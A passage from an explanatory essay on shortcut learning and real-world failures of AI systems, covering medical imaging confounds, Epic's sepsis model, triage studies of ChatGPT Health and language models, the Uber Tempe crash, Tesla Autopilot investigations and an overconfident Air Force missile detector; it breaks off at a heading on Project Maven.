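Caruana's group later used pneumonia records to train a model that adds up separate contributions from each item, such as age or asthma, and from some pairs of items. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a doctor who sees this can correct that part of the model without changing the rest. Deleting asthma from the records would be less safe, because other items, such as asthma medicines, might still reveal which patients have it.

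This kind of reading works for a few dozen named items, but an image has thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a substitute that uses generated pictures. Researchers paired each of several skin-cancer classifiers with a program that makes altered versions of a lesion, some of which the classifier rates as more benign and some as more malignant. Human experts can then compare the two, and would see if the versions rated more malignant had gained ink or a ruler.

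### Traces that people can't see

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. These numbers contain traces of the camera that took the picture and of how software later compressed it. Experts can't spot these cues by eye, because neither the camera nor the compression visibly changes what the picture shows.

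To find out why, they took a standard collection of photographs, assigned each category of object one of 22 compression settings, and varied the share of pictures that had their category's setting instead of a random one. As that share rose, a simple classifier could more accurately identify the compression setting from the encoder's numbers, and also the make of the camera, which nobody had linked to the categories. When the link between category and compression setting was strong, the encoder became worse at recognising objects in ordinary pictures but better in pictures compressed by the same scheme, so using this shortcut would have raised its score on a held-out test.

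Collections of everyday photographs have weaker links of this sort. In a large set of pictures from the web, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs with captions about plots of land. Training an image encoder on copies with altered colours, blur or no colour made it much less sensitive to such traces. Blurring does little harm when the task is to recognise everyday objects, but it could do more harm than good on X-rays, where the evidence may itself be a faint detail.

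Stojnić and colleagues did not test medical images, but Zech's and DeGrave's groups built their X-ray classifiers from networks already trained on ImageNet, one of the collections in which the traces appear. Hospital images can also link the machine to the disease, because different departments use different machines and their patients have different rates of disease.

These failures are hard to find because auditors usually compare accuracy across the categories in hospital records, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such audits miss failures caused by features of the image signal that nobody records. Software that flags unusual images can miss them too, since a slight change in how a machine takes images may reduce accuracy without making any image look unusual. *Beyond Metadata* (2026)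 argues that remedies that rely on known groups, such as group DRO, have a similar weakness, because the groups that matter medically don't always match the information developers have.

Oakden-Rayner's clustering method doesn't need such records, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* raises a problem with it too. Training encourages a network to discard whatever doesn't help with its task, so differences between machines may vanish from the features that the software clusters. This is compatible with the encoders' traces if networks discard only the traces that don't help predict the label, as they did when Stojnić and colleagues varied the link. Clustering would then work better for shortcuts than for other faults, such as a machine whose pictures are too noisy.

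### From a confound to an injured patient

None of these audits counted injured patients. A shortcut can hurt someone only if a hospital uses the program, staff act on its answer, and nothing else corrects the mistake in time. Hospitals probably never used many of the COVID-19 detectors. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of radiology models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

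Doctors also have information that most of these programs lack. Zech and colleagues note that a shadow on an X-ray isn't enough to diagnose pneumonia without suggestive symptoms, and their networks had no access to the patient's history. A doctor who knows the patient may overrule a program's wrong answer or be persuaded by it, and tests on archived images can't show which would happen.

Comparisons with doctors are closer to practice, but they can also hide the errors that matter most. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a test of the AI program PanDerm on a realistic range of skin lesions. Dermatologists with over ten years' experience correctly sorted 74.2% of the lesions into nine categories, and PanDerm did about as well as mid-career doctors. PanDerm was best at separating benign from malignant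 lesions when measured by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cancers caught and the share of benign lesions identified as benign. It scored 0.82 and identified 94% of the benign lesions, so it must have caught only about 70% of the cancers. The doctors accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

Many of the cancers the program missed were on acral skin, such as the palms and soles, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), which covered what appears to be the same study. The researchers suspect that public training collections contain too few melanomas from these places. They also suggest that the program did worse because it had trained on close-ups, while the test pictures were taken from further away.

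The harm from a missed case depends on how the hospital uses the program. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within minutes, a program that misses a collapsed lung that has no chest drain may do no harm. The same mistake could leave the patient at the end of the queue if the program decides which X-rays the radiologist reads first.

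## AI in emergency care, observed in use and tested on written cases

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage is rating them as more urgent. The Emergency Severity Index is a five-level triage scale for emergency departments. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) estimates that 80% to 94% of US hospitals use it.

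People make many mistakes with this scale. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments, which compared the level each patient was given with the care they turned out to need. Staff over-triaged 28.9% of the visits and under-triaged 3.3%, a figure that is low partly because most visitors are not in danger. When patients who later needed a life-saving intervention arrived, staff failed to place about a third of them among the sickest.

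Imperfect software could therefore save lives, but only if it identified patients whom the staff would have missed and the staff acted on its warnings.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a program that gives every patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

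Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Only about one in eight of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in just 7% of the sepsis cases.

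In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of Wong's co-authors attributed Epic's higher figures to differences in the definition and timing of sepsis, not simply to error. Epic identified cases by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from two US government health agencies.

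### How a program can learn what doctors already know

A hospital bills for sepsis after a doctor has diagnosed it, and an order for antibiotics means somebody already suspects an infection. A program that learns to predict such bills or orders is partly learning to predict what doctors think. If its inputs include the doctors' orders, it can get much of the answer from them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors notice 80 of them and start antibiotics a few hours before sepsis appears in their records. They also give antibiotics to 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis, for other infections. A program that only raises an alarm after a patient's first dose would flag 80% of the sepsis cases before their recorded onset and only 10% of the other patients, giving it an AUC of 0.85. But every alarm would come after a doctor had acted, and there would be no alarm for the 20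 patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. If we count only the scores from before the first dose, the AUC drops to 0.5, the same as guessing.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives this and the use of labels that were not based on clinical criteria as possible reasons for that version's poor results elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside evaluations.

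A model can use antibiotics to identify sepsis, just as it can use chest drains to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays. This can happen at any hospital, so an external test may not reveal the problem. Researchers have to score only the predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspects sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Wong and new colleagues evaluated it in 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, right after each switched to it. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

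They also ended the evaluation period at the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, whichever came first. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. So its predictions mostly did not repeat what clinicians had already noticed, though its inputs still include the medicines patients receive.

To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the program caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

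| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

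The last row in the table covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. They are among the patients who matter most to an emergency department, but the program's scores are unreliable for them, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded them. If we count them as missed, the program catches about 42% of all cases at the Michigan threshold instead of 60%.

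The program did better at hospitals where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that begins later, in patients already in hospital for something else, is more complex and harder to predict. This explains the variation between hospitals, although a shortcut can cause a similar drop in accuracy.

Even the better label depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as a case only after someone has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the program flagged a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated, the study would record a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely.

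The program still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital, for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The study was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died. By Epic's count, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Alerts for dispatchers in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where software monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The trial tested whether the software's warnings changed what dispatchers did. Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions at once, and a dispatcher can talk the caller through them only after recognising the cardiac arrest.

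*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the software turns the conversation into text and passes it to a classifier. Every second, the classifier estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. During the trial, whenever that probability passed a set level, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

The software processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests that were included in the study. It recognised 85.0% of these arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It had scored 84.1% in an earlier test on recorded calls, so it did no worse on live ones.

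The alerts made little difference, though. Dispatchers who saw them recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), and those who did not recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). This difference could easily be chance, since by a rough calculation from these numbers the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 7. The average time to recognition was about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers started giving instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without.

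Dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but the difference would have been only 9.5 points even if every alert had led to recognition.

Dispatchers also failed to act on many of the alerts they saw. On average, an alert appeared 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, and in 22 calls the dispatcher never recognised it. The reason may be that 82% of the displayed alerts were false. Dispatchers also could not see why the software had flagged a call, so they had nothing to weigh against what the caller said. The trial did not test either explanation.

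If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would be worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

The software's rule worked as well on live calls as on recorded ones, so a shortcut need not explain this result. The trial instead showed a specification gap, because the developers had improved the software's ability to recognise arrests, but the service needed dispatchers to recognise more of them, and sooner.

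### A triage tool with better results

Taylor and colleagues reported more success with software that advises staff on triage levels. In their study, AI-supported triage was associated with better identification of critically ill patients and faster movement of patients through the department. Most accuracy studies can't show such changes in how a department works. It also matters that both improved together, because a department could speed up simply by rating more people as not urgent, but it would then probably miss more of the critically ill.

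It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the software. Staffing, crowding and training also affect how quickly patients move, and the study had no random assignment, unlike the Copenhagen trial, which decided at random who saw each alert. The last author, Scott Levin, is also the first author of *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of the same tool, TriageGO. That paper lists him as an employee of the company Danaher Diagnostics. A trial by people with no commercial connection to the tool would be valuable.

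AI has also done well at diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model received patients' medical profiles and histories from an emergency department. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This is encouraging, but diagnosing an illness is a different task from judging how quickly it will get worse, which ChatGPT Health had trouble doing.

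### ChatGPT Health and sixty written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health advice directly to the public, including how soon to see a doctor, with no nurse or dispatcher involved. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with test results and examination findings added. This made 60 written cases. They then varied four details in each: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. Four details with two values each give 16 combinations, so the researchers collected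 960 responses. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. In half of the cases only one of four levels was right, and these are the results for that half:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 65% over-triaged |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 7% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 23% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% under-triaged |

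The 52% at the bottom has attracted the most attention. It means that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for most of the figure, with 28 of 32 responses under-triaged, compared with 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis.

A separate test used four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the other 64 lowers the share of under-triaged emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the program would fail real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. In another small study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*,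 ChatGPT sent all five emergencies to hospital, including a stroke and a case of sepsis.

Comparing the 52% with the 3.3% of visits that hospital staff under-triaged would be wrong, because most of those visits were not emergencies. A closer comparison is with the third of patients needing life-saving care whom staff didn't place among the sickest. But those patients had all kinds of emergencies, and the 64 responses cover only two kinds.

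ChatGPT Health's answers about asthma suggest what went wrong. It identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but treated this as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the program recognises classic emergencies but does badly when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. They suggest that its training data may have contained too few of the most and least urgent cases.

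Both ideas are plausible, but the study doesn't test them. A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. To find out whether speaking in full sentences lowered the rating, the researchers would have had to remove that detail and ask the model again. The model might also have failed without any misleading cue, just because these cases were harder, like the subtle hip fractures that an X-ray network missed.

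### What a friend's remark and a blood test changed

The study does test some cues directly, and the best known of these results is an odds ratio of 11.7 for comments by friends and relatives. This result comes from the other half of the cases, in which the physicians considered either of two neighbouring levels acceptable. It therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is far more likely to underrate an emergency when the family plays down the symptoms, as people sometimes think. In these cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a comment and 8 of 240 without one, which gives a plain odds ratio of about 4.5. The figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between cases, and its margin of error runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

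Some of the comments were falsely reassuring and others were falsely alarming. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. With a comment present, 30 of the 32 shifts stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. So the comments did influence the program, but there is little evidence here that they made it dangerous. They had no significant effect in the cases with a single right answer.

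The most disturbing result came from a case describing a patient with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. A banner offering help from a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood test results. Normal blood tests don't show whether a patient is at risk of suicide, so they should have made no difference.

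The researchers looked at seven such scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for 4 of the 14 versions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* quotes Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, as saying that the alerts were inverted relative to risk, because they appeared less reliably when a patient had named a method. The banner appeared for one of the six versions with active suicidal thoughts and a named method, and for three of the other eight. These counts are too small to establish that naming a method makes the banner less likely, but they are enough to show that nobody can rely on the banner.

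Race made no statistically significant difference to under-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of the Black patients and 14.3% of the white ones, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. For ketoacidosis with laboratory results, it under-triaged Black patients in four of eight responses and white patients in one of eight. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the result justifies a larger test but does not establish a difference.

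One can object that people don't normally give the program tidy case summaries or ask it to choose one of four levels. In an ordinary conversation, it might ask a question that reveals the danger, or tell the patient to go to hospital if their breathing gets worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, so the program would probably do no better with them. Both arguments have merit, and only a test with real conversations could settle the question. The researchers also tested only one version of the program, over three days in January, and an update may have changed its behaviour since.

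### One detail changed in a real record

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The study came closer to real conditions by using records of real emergency patients from two US academic hospitals. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked several language models which to see first. With only neutral clinical information, the models picked the patient who would get worse at a rate well above chance.

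The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department made every model switch to the wrong patient in some comparisons, up to 9.4% depending on the model and hospital. A history of psychiatric emergencies had a similar effect, up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

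This design has an advantage over the ChatGPT Health study, because the right answer comes from what happened to the patients, not from a panel of physicians. But it counts only the harm the detail does, because the detail always went to the patient who would get worse. If frequent visitors really do get worse less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that took this into account would make more mistakes on the altered records but fewer in a real waiting room. The same question arose about surgeons' ink beside a mole, which was partly a fair signal.

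A second comparison partly answers this objection. The researchers expressed what they considered the same idea in neutral and in stigmatising words, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The difference must come from the wording if both versions carry the same information, but they don't match perfectly. One neutral phrase described an established patient with several chronic conditions, and chronic illness is itself a reason to worry.

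UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) takes the result as a sign that such tools may share the stigmas of human staff. Doctors and nurses sometimes take frequent visitors less seriously, and language models learn from what people write. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that stigmatising language, which is common and often unintended in clinicians' notes about patients, skews the decisions of language models as well. If these models also help write the notes, they could pass a stigma on to the next program that reads those notes.

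### Which of these findings show a shortcut

The UT Southwestern study shows that the models used a shortcut, because changing only the suspected cue produced wrong answers. Its comparison of wordings makes it the best demonstration in the group. Jarrett and colleagues tested finished models and did not trace the wording back to the training data, so where the models learned to respond to these words is still a guess.

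The vanishing crisis banner also meets this standard, but only for a single scenario. It may not be a shortcut in the usual sense, because the banner comes from the platform and may depend on a separate filter. If a programmer wrote that filter's rules by hand, the fault is an ordinary software error that didn't come from training. The friends' remarks influenced the program's answers but rarely made them wrong.

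There is strong reason to suspect that Epic's first sepsis model relied on a shortcut, because its inputs included antibiotics and it did poorly when measured against clinicians' recognition of sepsis. But ending the evaluation period early also removes the most obvious cases, which any program would find easier. Running the same model without antibiotics as an input would distinguish between the two explanations. The under-triaged asthma attacks and the second sepsis model's differences between hospitals only resemble the effects of shortcuts, because difficult cases could explain the errors in both.

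The demonstrations use altered records and written cases because researchers can't give a real patient a false psychiatric history to see whether it changes who gets treated first. Studies of AI in use revealed problems that written cases could not have shown. Copenhagen's dispatchers passed over correct alerts, and nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis patients fell ill before the software had the blood count it needed.

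A hospital could get some of the benefits of both kinds of study by running a triage program on its current patients without showing staff the results. The program would assess each patient twice, once from the record as staff wrote it and once from a copy without labels such as "frequent visitor". The hospital could then check which version better predicted who got worse, without delaying anyone's treatment.

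## Accident investigations and military field reports

Accident investigators depend on what the machine recorded. They can often work out what happened in each fraction of a second, but rarely get to rerun the system with one detail changed to check whether it relied on a shortcut.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

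The software detected objects using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

Whenever an object's class changed, however, the software stopped using its past positions and started again. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. By default, it also did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

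| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
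| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that to work.

The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for any emergency that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits.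 The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay did less harm than the discarded positions. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had begun to brake immediately within both limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39 mph.

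Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's past positions when its class changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In the simulation, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The simulation was Uber's own, and it tested many changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

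### Which fault caused the Uber crash

In one sentence of its report, the NTSB says the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Read literally, this describes something close to a shortcut. If most pedestrians in the training data were at crosswalks, a program could learn to recognise them partly by the crosswalk. But in its analysis, the NTSB says the software could identify pedestrians and only failed to account for their crossing elsewhere. The bicycle may also have contributed to the error. Testing the software on the same scene with the woman at a crosswalk, and then without the bicycle, would help separate these explanations.

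The software's other faults were in its design. Engineers had decided that it should ignore an object's past positions after reclassifying it, and more training data would not have changed that. Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they occasionally met such pedestrians, and the operators' training covered the hazard.

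The braking delay, like the alarm threshold for emergency calls, was a choice between two errors that do unequal harm. Uber accepted a greater risk of braking too late in return for fewer false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene when the system braked too late. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, so the delay may have had very little benefit.

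The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up five seconds later. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

But the NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture for making this likely. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. People are poor at monitoring automation and are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can leave its operator less ready for the failures that remain.

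Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with the factory braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

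### Autopilot and stopped emergency vehicles

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after 11 reported collisions with vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports 16 collisions, after investigators added six and removed one. Some of the 16 involved road maintenance trucks instead of emergency vehicles.

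Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds. NHTSA had detailed data on 11 of the crashes. None of the 11 drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' data. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all.

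The cars sometimes detected the obstacle. Their collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the 16 crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

NHTSA then widened its review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot wasn't on, or the crash was unrelated. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions with something in the car's path. In the others, the car left the road, either on a slippery surface or after the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering.

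NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. In 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of 135 incidents, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. Hands on the wheel are a proxy for attention, and a person can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. This resembles the proxy labels in hospital data, except that Autopilot used the proxy to check the driver, not as a training metric. NHTSA also criticised the design for discouraging drivers from steering, because trying to adjust the car's course switched off the automatic steering. Other companies' systems let the driver steer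 and then resumed.

None of this explains why Autopilot didn't stop for the vehicles in front of it. Flashing lights and vehicles parked across a lane may have been too unlike its training data. It may have learned a shortcut, or engineers may have made it slow to brake for stationary objects to avoid false alarms. A crash log could look the same in all three cases. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve detection of emergency lights in the dark, but such an update doesn't show what went wrong earlier.

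In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million, for a software update meant to strengthen the warnings and controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened a new one the same day. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA lists 20 crashes of cars that had received the update, and objects that owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that part. In tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether the update works.

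NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which still requires a supervising driver. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency escalated an inquiry into nine crashes in conditions such as fog, dust and sun glare, a step that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine. NHTSA's opening document (2026) focuses on whether the system can detect that its view of the road has deteriorated and warn the driver in time. Designers can't prevent fog, so a system that relies on cameras needs to recognise when it can't see well enough.

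In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report three more fatal US crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on, though this does not establish that the system caused the crash. They also question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

### A missile detector that was wrong and sure of itself

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test that closely resembles the tank story. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks. An experimental program had performed well at detecting a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then had to detect several missiles from almost directly overhead, using data from a different sensor. By Simpson's estimate, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time",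 but its own confidence estimate was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

Unlike the tank story, this account comes from a named official describing a recent test. But it was spoken and doesn't include the number of images or a definition of "right", so we can't calculate a margin of error or tell how many of the mistakes were false alarms.

The test shows a distribution shift, but that doesn't necessarily mean the program had learned a shortcut. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. A missile looks different from above, so a program that relied entirely on the missile's shape from the side could have failed too. The radar network that Shaya tested also did badly on vehicles when its training data didn't show them from the angle tested.

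Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls systems like this brittle because they can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Training on more varied pictures should help, but foreign missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians and streetlights, so developers of military software have begun to train it on artificial images generated from real ones.

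Simpson found the confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a detector reports 100 missiles, of which 25 are real, and acting on a false report does three times as much harm as ignoring a real missile. By the threshold rule, a user should act only on reports that have more than a 3/4 chance of being right.

| Detector's confidence in each report | What the user does | Cost |
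|---|---|---|
| 25% | Ignores all 100 | 25 |
| 90% | Acts on all 100 | 225 |

The two detectors are equally accurate, but the overconfident one does nine times as much harm. This result depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a missile were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting would be 1/11, and the user would act on every report from either detector.

Misplaced confidence also weakens the effect of other evidence. Suppose an analyst notices a detail in the picture that is nine times as common in false alarms as in real detections. Someone who started from 90% would now put the chance of a missile at 50%, while the correct starting point of 25% would have given less than 4%. In practice, the analyst might never look, because a busy unit will probably check the doubtful reports first, and this detector's scores would have steered it away from the reports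 that most needed checking.

### Project Maven in the snow

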